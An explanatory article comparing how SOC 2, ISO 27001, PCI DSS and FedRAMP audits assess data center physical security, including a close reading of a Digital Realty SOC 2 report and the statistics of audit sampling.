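# What SOC 2, ISO 27001, PCI DSS and FedRAMP audits verify about data center physical security

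## The four audits and who performs them

Companies and governments rent space or computing in data centers instead of keeping all their servers on their own premises. Data center operators guard their buildings against intruders who could steal a disk, attach a device or cut the power, and they cite four audit regimes as evidence that this protection works. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's safeguards. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, and FedRAMP is the US government's program for vetting cloud services. All four cover physical security but deal mostly with other things, such as passwords, software updates and staff training.

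A customer who rents computing from a large cloud company usually cannot inspect its data centers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps their locations confidential and offers its auditors' reports instead of tours, which it says would give outsiders physical access to a building many customers share. *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, from the British government's adviser on physical security, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), recommends a visit in person as the best way to check a prospective provider. Operators that rent out floor space often do give tours. But a tour shows the fence and guards only at the time of the visit, and a visitor cannot tell from it whether the operator cancelled the badges of people who have left.

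The customer is still responsible for its data, because a company's management keeps its responsibility for work it hands to a supplier (Journal of Accountancy, *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting*, 2011). The same article explains that a supplier's own account of its security is a weak basis for trust because suppliers had no agreed criteria for what an adequate description should contain or for judging whether their safeguards worked. An audit is meant to provide both sets of criteria and an outsider to apply them.

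Three terms recur in all four regimes. A control is a measure that an organization says it has in place, such as badge readers at every entrance. A criterion, or requirement, is a result the organization must achieve under the standard, and auditors judge controls against it. The scope is the set of sites, services and systems that the audit covers. The audit provides no assurance about a building outside the scope, even if the company holds certificates. The company that signs the customer's contract may not run the building. In that case, it can often count its host's audited controls toward its own audit, which is called inheritance.

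### The building

Operators arrange protection in layers, so that a person who gets past one meets another. The outermost layer is the perimeter. Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* lists an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, overlapping thermal cameras and guards who patrol day and night. At the building entry, guards and machines check identity. At some doors, Google employees swipe a badge and then step into a "circle lock", a tube-shaped doorway that checks the badge and scans their eyes. Next comes the data hall, the room where servers stand in tall metal frames called racks. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, each person needs more than one proof of identity to enter a server room and a badge to leave it, and an alarm sounds if someone forces the door or holds it open. The last layer is the rack itself, or a cage, which is a locked mesh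 enclosure around several racks. This layer matters most in a shared building, where competitors' machines may stand a few meters apart. In such buildings, NPSA holds the customer responsible for limiting access to its own equipment.

Data centers have rules about who may pass their locked doors. An AWS employee who wants to enter must apply, give a business reason and specify which layer of the data center they need, and the permission expires after a set time. Visitors must show identification, sign in and walk with an escort. These rules produce records, including applications, approvals, visitor logs and alarm histories. Much of physical security auditing consists of reading such records, because an auditor who arrives in autumn can't watch who came through a door in February but can read the log.

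The environmental systems keep the machines running. Data centers have backup power so that the servers never lose electricity, usually batteries for the first minutes and diesel generators after that. The servers turn nearly all of that electricity into heat, which cooling equipment removes. Smoke detectors and suppression systems protect against fire, and AWS puts both in its networking, mechanical and infrastructure spaces. Data centers also have leak detectors and a way to drain the water. A building management system, the computer that controls ventilation and cooling, may also link to the fire alarms. NPSA advises customers to ask who has access to it, since a disruption could take down their own service.

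### The four regimes

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants. In practice, it replaced SAS 70, an auditing standard for controls that affect a customer's financial statements. Customers often asked for SAS 70 reports on matters unrelated to financial reporting, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and the AICPA created SOC 2 to meet that demand.

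A SOC 2 report informs a service company's customers about the systems that serve them. An AICPA committee wrote the criteria, which AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) sets out under the five headings in its title. The company hires and pays a certified public accountant (CPA) and decides which services and headings the report will cover. The report contains the company's description of the system, a written assertion by the company's management and the accountant's opinion. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) restricts the report to people who know enough about the system to understand it, including customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. Anyone may read a SOC 3 report, which is short and omits the detailed tests. A SOC 2 report has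 no expiry date, but it covers a past period, and customers usually want a new one each year. AWS issues one every six months, each covering twelve months, about six weeks after the period ends.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission first published ISO 27001 in 2005, and the current edition dates from 2022. The standard covers information of every kind, on paper as well as on disks. It sets requirements for a management system, which consists of the policies, risk assessments and reviews an organization uses to decide which controls it needs. ISO does not issue certificates, so a company that wants one hires a certification body. That body may be accredited, meaning that a national accreditation body has formally recognized its competence. Accreditation is optional, and ISO says that a body without it is not necessarily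 disreputable.

The result is a certificate that states its scope. Companies share it freely, and ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs outsiders to IAF CertSearch, a database where they can check certificates from accredited bodies. The auditors' findings normally stay between the company and the certification body. A certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year, according to *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System* from NSF, an accredited certification body.

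The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card brands founded, writes PCI DSS. Its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) sets baseline measures to protect payment account data, which means card numbers and the data that go with them, such as security codes and PINs. One of its twelve principal requirements is to restrict physical access to cardholder data. The card brands and the acquirers, the banks that process card payments for merchants, decide who must comply, rather than the Council. The standard also applies to companies that could affect the security of card data without handling any themselves, so it can cover a data center operator whose customers keep card data in the building.

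A Qualified Security Assessor, approved by the PCI Security Standards Council and paid by the audited company, usually performs the PCI DSS audit. Smaller businesses can often fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead. The assessor writes a detailed Report on Compliance for the acquirer or card brand, while customers generally see a shorter Attestation of Compliance. AWS provides its attestation through the same download portal as its SOC reports. Card brands' programs generally require a new assessment every year.

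FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, dates from 2011 and protects US government data in commercial cloud services. Its rules changed substantially in 2026. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a FedRAMP "authorization" is now called a certification, and the Low, Moderate and High levels are now Classes B, C and D, with a transitional Class A below them. Providers can follow one of two routes. The older, Rev5, checks a service against a list of government security controls, and the newer, 20x, checks it against short statements of outcome. The new rules have applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026 and will apply to existing certifications and new Rev5 ones from January 1, 2027, so both sets of terms are currently in use.

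The firms that assess cloud providers for FedRAMP are now called "independent assessors". The memorandum that set up the program called them third-party assessment organizations, or 3PAOs. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that Congress later made FedRAMP itself responsible for assessment and allowed it to use outside firms. The cloud provider still hires and pays the assessor. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules for Class B, the assessment must be no more than three months old when the provider applies, and the provider is responsible for the accuracy of the whole certification package, including the assessor's contributions. The package is meant for federal agencies, but FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) says that some facts, such as the name of the current assessor and the date of the next report, should be public. The provider must report every quarter to keep its certification.

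| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | PCI DSS | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | AICPA | ISO and IEC | PCI Security Standards Council | US government |
| Made to protect | Customers of a service company | An organization's information | Payment account data | Federal data in cloud services |
| Auditor | CPA | Certification body | Qualified Security Assessor, or the company itself | Independent assessor |
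| Result | Report with an opinion | Certificate | Report on Compliance and Attestation of Compliance | Certification, based on a package of evidence |
| Readers | Customers and others who know the system | Anyone, for the certificate | Acquirers and card brands; customers see the attestation | Federal agencies; some facts public |
| Duration | No expiry; usually renewed yearly | Three years, with yearly audits | Usually one year | Continues with quarterly reports |

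In each regime, then, the auditor's client is the company under audit, which is one reason the oversight of audit firms matters.

### Reading a result

A SOC 2 audit ends in an attestation, not a certification, although vendors often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on whether the company has described its controls fairly and whether those controls were adequate. Certification is a decision that an organization or service meets a standard. Under ISO 27001, the audit team recommends whether to certify, and other people at the certification body decide. FedRAMP adopted the term "certification" in 2026 to avoid confusion with the "authorization to operate", a separate approval that a federal agency gives. PCI DSS uses "attestation" in a different sense, because its Attestation of Compliance is a form that records the outcome of an assessment,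 not an accountant's opinion.

A customer with questions about doors and cameras may learn more from a SOC 2 attestation than from an ISO 27001 certificate, which doesn't list the auditor's tests or their results. A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists both, including each exception, a case in which a control did not work as described. If a test of visitor logs found a missing signature, for example, the customer can see that and decide how much it matters.

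A control can also exist without working, so SOC 2 has two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion, as of one date, on whether the description matches what is there and whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period chosen by the company's management. For an alarm on a data hall door, Type 1 requires only that the alarm is installed and would, if it worked, alert someone to a forced door. Type 2 requires evidence from across the period, such as records of alarms and how the guards responded. FedRAMP makes a related distinction between verification, which establishes whether the provider implemented what it documented, and validation, which establishes whether the implementation produces the intended result. Under its guidance to assessors, documents cannot prove that a measure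 exists or works.

Even a control that worked every day for a year may not stop a capable intruder. A SOC 2 audit assesses whether controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements under the applicable criteria. An operator that never promised to keep out a trained burglary team can therefore get a clean opinion without showing that it could. According to AWS's *Data Layer*, outside auditors examine the company on more than 2,600 requirements a year, and on site they may interview employees, watch camera feeds, observe entrances and hallways, and examine access devices and cameras. These are good ways to find a broken access reader or a door that staff prop open, but the list doesn't include trying to break in.

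Specialists in protective security choose defenses according to the likely attacker. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) advises owners to counter forcible attacks, such as theft or terrorism, by deterring attackers, detecting them early and delaying them until help arrives. What matters most is therefore how long a fence or door can hold out. Delay is the wrong measure against espionage, because a spy succeeds by going unnoticed, so the agency recommends barriers, access control and detection as close to the equipment as possible. It also advises owners to look for ways in that bypass the doors, such as ventilation ducts wide enough for a person and unlocked covers over cable pits. In its own planning, Google (2024) also models attackers who already have legitimate access to the data center floor. Such a person has a valid badge, and the log of their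 visits would look in order to an auditor.

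## SOC 2: what one report on 18 data center buildings tested

Three of the SOC 2 criteria deal directly with the building. CC6.4 requires a company to restrict physical access to its facilities and protected information assets, such as data centers and stores of backup media, to authorized personnel. CC6.5 covers disposal and allows a company to stop protecting equipment only after making the data on it harder to read or recover. A1.2 requires the company to design, maintain and monitor environmental protections, backups and the means of recovery. The common criteria, marked "CC", apply whichever headings a company chooses. A1.2 belongs to the availability heading, so a company that leaves availability out of its audit can get a SOC 2 report that doesn't cover its generators.

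### The company writes its own controls

All three criteria refer to the company's own objectives, and none specifies a fence height, a number of guards or how long to keep video. According to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company addresses its risks through suitably designed controls, and applying the criteria to a real case takes judgment. Colby (2023) writes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the criteria document does not define those controls. One operator can therefore state that it keeps video for 30 days and another for 90 days. The auditor tests each company against its own number, and both can get a clean opinion.

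The criteria come with "points of focus", more detailed guidance that looks like a checklist. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) describes them as considerations that could apply to a company's controls, and explains that the AICPA revised them in late 2022 without changing the criteria. Ignoring a point of focus is not in itself a failure. The company and its auditor decide together whether its controls materially meet the criterion, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

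In practice, operators choose from common measures. For CC6.4, Kirkpatrick (2019) suggests locks, fences or gates, cameras, access cards, biometric readers and guards in *SOC 2 Academy*. He also insists that the auditor visit the site, because he sees no other way to verify that these measures are in place and working.

### The Digital Realty report

SOC 2 reports have restricted distribution, so outsiders rarely see how an auditor applies these criteria to a real building. However, ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, has published Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* for 2023 among the documents of its program for new domain endings. Digital Realty rents out data center space on six continents. The report covers 18 of its buildings, 16 in Frankfurt and two in Düsseldorf. The auditor, Schellman, signed its opinion in March 2024.

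The report covers five services: suites and cabinets, physical security, cooling and ventilation, fire detection and suppression, and power. It leaves out internet access, Digital Realty's joint ventures, and cross-connects, which are the cables that link customers' equipment inside the building. The company recommends that customers ask their account executive which data center serves them, since the report doesn't cover its other buildings. According to the company, no supplier's controls were relevant to the audit, so there were none to exclude.

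Schellman judged the security controls against Digital Realty's promise to maintain "commercially reasonable industry standards for physical security and protection". The company lists some supporting requirements, such as walls, controlled doors or gates and staffed reception desks. But it doesn't specify what kind of attacker the buildings should withstand or how long a door should hold, so a customer could not easily show that the company had broken its promise. The promises are also those common to most customers, so the opinion may not cover extra guards that a bank has negotiated for its own suite.

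Schellman gave a clean opinion on all three matters a Type 2 report covers: the description, the design of the controls and their operation from January 1 to December 31, 2023. In the assertion that accompanies the opinion, management confirms the same points only "to the best of our knowledge and belief". A note defines that phrase as the actual current knowledge of one person, the senior vice president of global operations.

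The clearest explanation of why Type 1 reports describe a single date is in a 2007 draft by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The audit office of the US Congress attached the draft to its comments on the proposal (GAO, 2008). The draft covered a related report, on controls that matter to customers' financial statements, and called the two types A and B. The board expected companies to want a Type A report when a service was too new to have a track record. Auditors do not test the operation of controls for a Type A report, so it gives readers no basis for relying on those controls without further work. The board worried that a Type A report covering a whole period would suggest that readers could rely on them.

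A Type 2 report has to supply that missing evidence. Schellman used three kinds of test. Inquiry means asking staff about a control, in person or by phone, email or web conference. Observation means watching a process, or looking at a system or place, during fieldwork. Inspection means examining records such as approvals, system settings and logged events, sometimes tracing an event forward to its outcome and sometimes back to the approval that should have come before it.

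KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) ranks inspection above observation and inquiry, and puts reperformance, in which auditors carry out a control again, on the same level as inspection. The ranking makes sense even though KPMG sells these audits and wants buyers to choose established firms over cheaper newcomers. A guard may misremember what happened in March, while a ticket dated that month is less likely to be wrong. In the Digital Realty report, no test of building controls relies on inquiry alone, and none uses reperformance.

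### Doors, badges and cameras

Digital Realty lists seven controls under CC6.4. Schellman's result for each was "No exceptions noted."

| Digital Realty's control | Schellman's test |
|---|---|
| Physical access controls restrict entry to the data centers and movement within them | Observed the systems at each data center, including two-factor authentication, badges showing the wearer's role, visitor logs and escorts "as needed" |
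| Staff document each request for access, and the relevant authorizer approves it | Inspected the requests for a sample of people who received access during the year |
| At least once a year, staff review which Digital Realty employees and contractors can enter customer suites, and remove unnecessary access | Inspected the most recent reviews |
| Digital Realty employees and contractors who leave lose access within one business day of notification | Inspected tickets and access lists for a sample of people who left during the year |
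| Escorted visitors give back their badges at the end of the day | Observed the visitor process and inspected the written procedures |
| Cameras monitor and record the perimeter and the inside of the data centers | Observed the cameras |
| Video systems keep footage for at least 90 days, or for the longest time local law allows | Inspected images dated during the year |

The test of access requests is one of the better ones because Schellman started with people who had received access and looked back for the approval. If it had started with approved requests, it would have missed any badge issued without approval. But the list covers only access granted in 2023, so the test could not find a badge that a guard gave a friend in 2021, even if it still worked.

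The annual review might catch this, but only if the friend was an employee or contractor of Digital Realty with access to customer suites. Many people who enter a shared data center work for its customers. Digital Realty has customers manage their own people's access through an online portal, and it cancels a badge when an authorized person asks. If a customer dismisses an engineer and forgets to tell the data center, the engineer's badge keeps working. Neither the annual review nor the test of departures would detect this, because both cover only Digital Realty's own people. The company advises customers to review their access lists periodically, but it also states that its controls achieve its commitments without any matching controls on the customer's side. That is hard to reconcile with a system that depends on customers to report who has left.

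The control on departures also has a gap, because the deadline of one business day runs from when the personnel department sends its notice. Security staff can meet the deadline even if that notice goes out a week late. Schellman's description of the test doesn't mention checking dates against the person's last day at work.

Schellman tested the doors, visitor controls and cameras mainly by observation, which provides less evidence about the year as a whole. Looking at a camera shows that it is there, but not whether it was recording on a given night in July. The images that Schellman inspected for the video control could only show that the system had footage from some dates. For the visitor controls, Schellman watched the process and read the procedures, but it could easily have tested a longer period by choosing thirty dates and comparing the badges issued with the badges returned. It did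 cover every building for the access systems, rather than checking a few and assuming that the others were the same.

Other criteria in the report add some evidence about the guards. Digital Realty claims that security staff watch door events in real time and acknowledge each alert. Schellman observed the staff at each data center and inspected badge histories and a sample of security incident tickets. These tests support the claim that someone responds when an alarm sounds, at least for recorded alarms.

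In these tests, no auditor tried to get past a control, for example by using a cancelled badge at a reader, holding a door open to see whether a guard came, or following an employee through without a badge. SOC 2 does not require Schellman to make such attempts. But a customer who reads "No exceptions noted" beside a claim that access controls "restrict access" could easily think that someone had tried to get past them.

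Digital Realty's description of the buildings includes some rules that are not among the controls Schellman lists as tested. For example, it says that only certain teams may use master keys, and only in emergencies, and that visitors must show government-issued photo identification. Schellman's opinion covers the fairness of the description as a whole, so it presumably checked such statements somehow, but the report doesn't show how. The master key rule is more important to test than most, because anyone with a master key can bypass the card readers.

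Schellman tested disposal, which falls under CC6.5, the least. Digital Realty has a written policy on wiping or destroying media, and it gives customers a receipt after it destroys their data. Schellman read the policy and inspected one disposal ticket, which shows that the process worked at least once. That would be very weak evidence for a cloud company that owns thousands of disks full of customer data, but it matters less here because Digital Realty has little access to customer data and its customers look after their own machines.

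### Power, cooling and fire

The five controls under A1.2 also came through without an exception.

| Digital Realty's control | Schellman's test |
|---|---|
| Building management systems monitor the environmental systems and alert the facility team when readings pass set limits | Inspected the settings and example alerts |
| Emergency recovery plans guide staff when something unexpected causes a disruption | Inspected the plan |
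| The data centers have fire detection and suppression equipment, backup batteries, generators and cooling systems | Observed the equipment |
| Outside specialists inspect and maintain this equipment at least once a year, and management keeps their reports | Inspected maintenance reports alongside the maintenance calendar |
| Security staff have daily tasks that include monitoring environmental systems | Inspected the guards' written orders |

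The auditor relies mostly on the maintenance reports. An accountant can confirm that a diesel generator exists, but probably cannot tell whether it will start. The specialist who serviced it can judge that much better, so the auditor checks that the specialist came and left a report. The reader of the SOC 2 report is therefore relying on an engineer whose name does not appear in it. Schellman stated that it read the maintenance reports to determine that the equipment had been inspected during the year. The SOC 2 report does not describe what the specialists found or whether anyone fixed it.

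The evidence that the backup power works is somewhat better. Digital Realty says it tests its batteries and generators under load as part of its disaster recovery exercises. Under criterion A1.3, Schellman inspected the results of annual recovery tests at a sample of the buildings. Schellman does not disclose which buildings or how many were in the sample, so a customer cannot know whether its own was included.

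The tests also provide little evidence about whether the equipment is adequate. Digital Realty describes two kinds of fire suppression. One releases gas, and the other uses water but keeps its pipes dry until both a heat-sensitive link melts and a detector sends a signal, so one faulty sensor cannot soak the servers. The company also writes that its cooling plant has more capacity than the buildings need. A customer would want an engineer to confirm these claims, but none of Schellman's listed tests measures the cooling capacity or examines whether the suppression system suits the room it protects.

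KPMG advises readers to check how specific an auditor's test descriptions are, because generic wording may indicate shallow work. By that standard, the Digital Realty tests are mixed. For departures, Schellman names the three records it compared. For cameras, it doesn't say how many it looked at or whether any were out of order. Under the control on building management systems, alerts go to the facility team, but Schellman's test refers to alerts to IT personnel. This small error has no bearing on whether the alarms work, but it suggests that nobody read the line closely before the report was issued.

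### The table of government controls

At the back of the report, a table matches Digital Realty's SOC 2 controls to the Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog. A customer that has to satisfy the government's rules might copy this table into its own paperwork, but Schellman tested only the individual controls, not the claim that they satisfy the PE controls. The table is in a section that Digital Realty provides itself, and Schellman writes that its examination did not extend to that section.

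Many of the matches are reasonable. For PE-2, which covers authorizing people to enter, the company cites its access requests, annual review and process for departures. For PE-11, which covers emergency power, it cites batteries and generators.

PE-15 shows how the table can mislead. It covers water damage and requires shutoff or isolation valves that are accessible, working and known to key staff. For this requirement, Digital Realty's table only refers to the controls listed for PE-9, which covers power equipment and cabling. Those controls are the alerts from the building management system and the inventory of fire equipment, batteries, generators and cooling, and they don't mention valves. The table gives the same reference for PE-12, on emergency lighting, though the controls don't mention lights either. For PE-10, on emergency power shutoff, the table adds the company's recovery plans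 but doesn't mention a shutoff switch.

The buildings probably have shutoff valves. A modern data center without a way to turn off the water would be unusual, and Digital Realty lists inspection reports on water intrusion among the data it keeps. But this table has no evidence about the valves, so a customer who needs it would have to ask for the plumbing records or inspect the buildings in person.

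### What a sample can reveal

The most informative tests under CC6.4 are those of access requests and departures. For both, the auditor examined only a sample of the population, meaning all the events that the control should have governed, such as every grant of access in 2023. Digital Realty's report does not give the size of the sample or the population. Schellman explains only that it used professional judgment, considering the rate of failure it could tolerate, the rate it expected, the audit risk and the nature of the population.

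Leaving out sample sizes is normal. PCAOB's *Service Organizations*, a 1995 interpretation for an earlier kind of report on service companies, called for the sample size when the auditor found a relevant exception, but not for the population size. GAO supported a similar rule for a related standard in 2008, arguing that readers could misinterpret a sample size without its context. A reader may indeed think that 25 items out of 3,000 is a far worse sample than 25 out of 300, though the two estimate the failure rate almost equally well. But without the sample size, a reader who understands sampling can't judge the test.

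If a share p of the items in a large population is faulty and the auditor picks n items at random, each item has a 1 − p chance of being sound. The chance that all n are sound is then (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of items at fault | Chance that 25 items reveal it | Chance that 60 items reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 72% | 95% |
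| 1 in 100 | 22% | 45% |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 1.3% | 3% |

A sample of 25 is therefore likely to include a failure if the control fails one time in ten, but not if it fails one time in a hundred.

The same formula gives the highest fault rate compatible with a clean sample. For 25 items with no faults, at 95% confidence, that is the rate p at which (1 − p)^25 equals 5%, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. If a group of buildings had 2,000 active badges and an auditor found nothing wrong with 25 of them, more than 200 could still be improper. The true number may well be zero, but the auditor can't determine that from the sample alone.

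Samples of about this size are common. Linford & Co, an audit firm that performs SOC 2 examinations, says its published sampling approach is aligned with the AICPA's sampling guide. In its example, a company has 389 employees who should all have attended security training, and the auditor checks 25 of them. If one missed the training, the auditor expands the sample to 40, and after a second failure, to 60. After a third, the auditor concludes that the control does not work. For a control that operates monthly, the firm checks three months out of twelve and reaches that conclusion after a single failure.

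Testing more items after a failure gives a weak control extra chances to pass. A control that fails one time in ten has about a 7% chance of passing all of the first 25 items, and about a one in eight chance of passing when the later rounds are included. A company can also pass with one or two recorded failures, so the exceptions in a report are worth reading even when the opinion is clean.

The auditor determines the sample size by deciding in advance how high a failure rate to tolerate, how many failures to expect and how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept. An older US auditing standard kept by the PCAOB, which regulates public companies' auditors, lists the same three factors. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked six large accounting firms what values they used when testing controls. The firms that gave figures usually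 expected no failures and tolerated a failure rate of 5% to 10%. For those values, the AICPA's tables give samples of 22 to 59 items at confidence levels of 90% to 95%. The formula above gives the same sizes, since 22 is the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 10% and 59 is the smallest for which 0.95^n is below 5%. The survey covered audits of financial statements, and firms that specialize in SOC 2 may choose different values.

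All of these figures are calculated for random samples. Five of the six firms also allowed "haphazard" selection, in which auditors pick items without a random method and try not to favor any. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that people find it difficult to avoid favoring some items. Schellman writes that it used judgmental selection in some cases, so the percentages are only a rough guide for those.

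A sample spread over 18 buildings can also miss a failure confined to one of them. If the staff of one building ignored the approval process all year, and each building granted access to the same number of people, one grant in 18 would be faulty. A random sample of 25 grants from all the buildings would then include none from that building about 24% of the time. Schellman might have avoided this by sampling every building, but it does not state whether it did.

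Auditors answer the complaint about rare faults by saying that they look for systematic failures and never undertook to find every error. AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* says auditors expect a sample to represent how often errors occur, not what the particular errors are like. If the personnel department regularly forgets to report departures, a sample of 25 will probably reveal it. A single badge missed in a good system is a different kind of problem, and anyone using it would still have to get past other controls, such as the second factor at the door and the guards who watch card activity.

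The answer holds for most of what SOC 2 covers. If one employee in 389 misses a training course, it does little harm. But a single working badge in the wrong hands may be all an intruder needs, and the intruder will look for that badge rather than pick one at random. If one badge among 2,000 is improper, a sample of 25 has a 1.25% chance of including it. The auditor would have to examine 1,900 badges to have a 95% chance of finding it.

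The arithmetic does not apply to most of what Schellman observed, because the AICPA generally does not count observation as sampling, although it notes in its guide that an auditor could design repeated observations of physical security as a sample. The AICPA also lets auditors test an automated control only once or a few times if they have checked the controls over changes to the system, because software does the same thing each time until someone alters it. That is a fair reason to look at a card reader once, but a less convincing one for a latch that wears out or a door that staff prop open in hot weather.

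Comparing the full list of active badges with the personnel records of everyone who should have one is a better test than a larger sample. The same guide notes that computer-assisted techniques may let auditors test every item in a population. Schellman tested whole populations in some cases, citing reasons such as small numbers and unusual events, but it sampled both access requests and departures. Kirkpatrick recommends that companies regularly check their own cards against those active in the system. In a shared building, that check would also need up-to-date staff lists from the customers.

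## ISO 27001: certifying a management system and sampling its sites

An ISO 27001 certificate covers a company's management system, not its buildings. Under the rules for companies with many sites from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, a certification body may issue a separate document for one site, but the document must not suggest that the site itself holds the certificate (IAF, 2023). Global ACI replaced the IAF on January 1, 2026, according to its *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026).

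An operator with a weak fence can therefore hold a valid certificate if it has assessed the risk, found it acceptable by its own criteria and obtained the responsible manager's approval.

### The fourteen physical controls

The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), lists 93 controls in Annex A. Fourteen of them, numbered 7.1 to 7.14, are physical.

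| Group | Controls | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter and entry | 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, 7.6 | Set perimeters around areas that hold information, control the entrances, secure offices and rooms, and have security measures for work in secure areas |
| Monitoring | 7.4 | Watch the premises continuously for unauthorized access |
| Environmental threats | 7.5 | Protect against natural disasters and other physical threats, deliberate or accidental |
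| Equipment and cabling | 7.8, 7.9, 7.12, 7.13 | Place equipment securely, protect it when it is off site, protect power and data cables from interception and damage, and maintain equipment correctly |
| Utilities | 7.11 | Protect computing facilities from power cuts and other utility failures |
| Media and disposal | 7.7, 7.10, 7.14 | Keep papers, removable media and screens out of view, manage storage media from purchase to disposal, and check that sensitive data is gone before equipment leaves or gets a new use |

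Each control is one sentence long, and none mentions guards, cameras, visitors or fire. Control 7.2 requires "appropriate" entry controls, which could mean a receptionist with a key or the circle locks that Google uses. Control 7.11 doesn't specify how many hours the generators must run. Control 8.14 covers spare capacity and requires enough redundancy to meet the availability requirements.

Some of the most important rules for controlling entry are also outside the physical group. Control 5.18 requires the company to grant, review and remove access rights, including badges, according to its own policy. Digital Realty's deadline of one business day for cancelling a badge would meet this requirement, but so would a deadline of one week if that were the company's policy.

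The only new control in the group is 7.4, which covers continuous monitoring. *ISO 27001 Annex A Control 7.4*, from the consultancy Advisera, describes it as completely new in the 2022 edition, and *Physical access control, physical security monitoring, CCTV, and more*, from the consultancy GRC Solutions, says it fills a gap in the old text. Before 2022, a company could have put its cameras under the more general controls on perimeters and entry. Now it has to address continuous monitoring specifically or explain why it doesn't need it. The control doesn't specify whether people, cameras or sensors do the monitoring, or how long to keep video.

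A companion standard, ISO 27002, gives much more detail on every control. Its guidance on monitoring, for example, covers the problem of someone disabling the system remotely, according to GRC Solutions. But ISO 27002 is only guidance, and companies are certified against ISO 27001. If a company ignores a suggestion in ISO 27002, an auditor still has to show that the company failed a requirement of ISO 27001 or broke one of its own rules.

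### The statement of applicability

A company doesn't have to adopt all 93 controls in Annex A. It sets its own criteria for how much risk it will accept, assesses its risks against them and decides which controls it needs. The controls can come from any source. The company then compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked any that are necessary.

The company records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, why it included them, whether it has implemented each one, and why it excluded any control in Annex A. The managers who own the risks approve a plan for dealing with them and accept whatever risk remains. ISO/IEC doesn't let a company exclude any of the requirements for the management system itself, such as internal audits and management reviews.

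A data center operator could hardly justify excluding control 7.2, on entry, though a software company whose equipment never leaves its office could reasonably exclude 7.9, on assets off site. For data centers, exclusion is therefore probably a smaller problem than variation in how strongly operators implement a control. Two operators can both list control 7.1 as implemented when one has an anti-climb fence with thermal cameras and the other has a locked front door. Their statements of applicability might look identical on that line, because the standard requires them to state only the reason for a control and whether it is implemented.

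The status column can list a control as necessary but not yet implemented, with a plan for finishing it. A customer who obtains the statement should therefore check which controls are in place. The standard doesn't require the company to show customers the statement.

### From the first documents to renewal

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, an additional one for information security. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) gave them until March 31, 2026 to use the current edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO/IEC, 2024) for all their clients.

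The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, including its risk assessment and statement of applicability, and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they look for evidence that the company follows its own policies and that its management system meets the standard. The first edition of the rules, ISO/IEC (2007), required auditors to conduct stage 2 at the company's sites and to review all the controls the company had selected.

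When auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor if it does not. A few missing signatures in a visitor log would normally be minor, whereas the lack of a working process for cancelling badges would probably be major. The certification body can grant the certificate only after the company has corrected any major nonconformities and the body has verified the corrections. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. A company can therefore receive its certificate while a known, minor fault at a door is still waiting for repair, and the certificate will not mention the fault.

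The auditors return each year for a surveillance audit and carry out a fuller renewal audit before the three-year certificate expires. Surveillance audits always cover the organization's internal audits, its management reviews and the faults found at the previous audit, but only selected parts of the rest of the management system. A year can therefore pass without an outside auditor inspecting a data center's perimeter fence.

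The rules also set the length of an audit. Under the 2007 edition, the first audit of a company with 300 people in scope started at 15 auditor days, including planning and reporting. Yearly surveillance was supposed to take about a third of that, or five days, and renewal about two thirds, or ten. Auditors then adjusted these figures for risk, complexity and other factors. The 2024 edition makes the annex on audit time mandatory and adds a new way to count people who perform certain identical activities.

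These visits are short for a standard this broad. If auditors divided 15 days equally among the current 93 controls, the 14 physical ones would get a little over two days, or about six hours in a surveillance year. Auditors don't divide their time equally, and they should spend more of it on physical controls when the client runs data centers. When a company has many sites, IAF also requires a separate calculation of audit time for each site visited.

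### How auditors check a door

The 2007 edition includes a guide to checking each control. It ranks the auditor's own observation as the best evidence and gives the example of checking that a door meant to be locked is locked. KPMG's ranking for SOC 2 puts records above observation, which suits a report that covers a whole period. But a lock that fails on the day of the visit is enough to show an ISO 27001 auditor that something is wrong.

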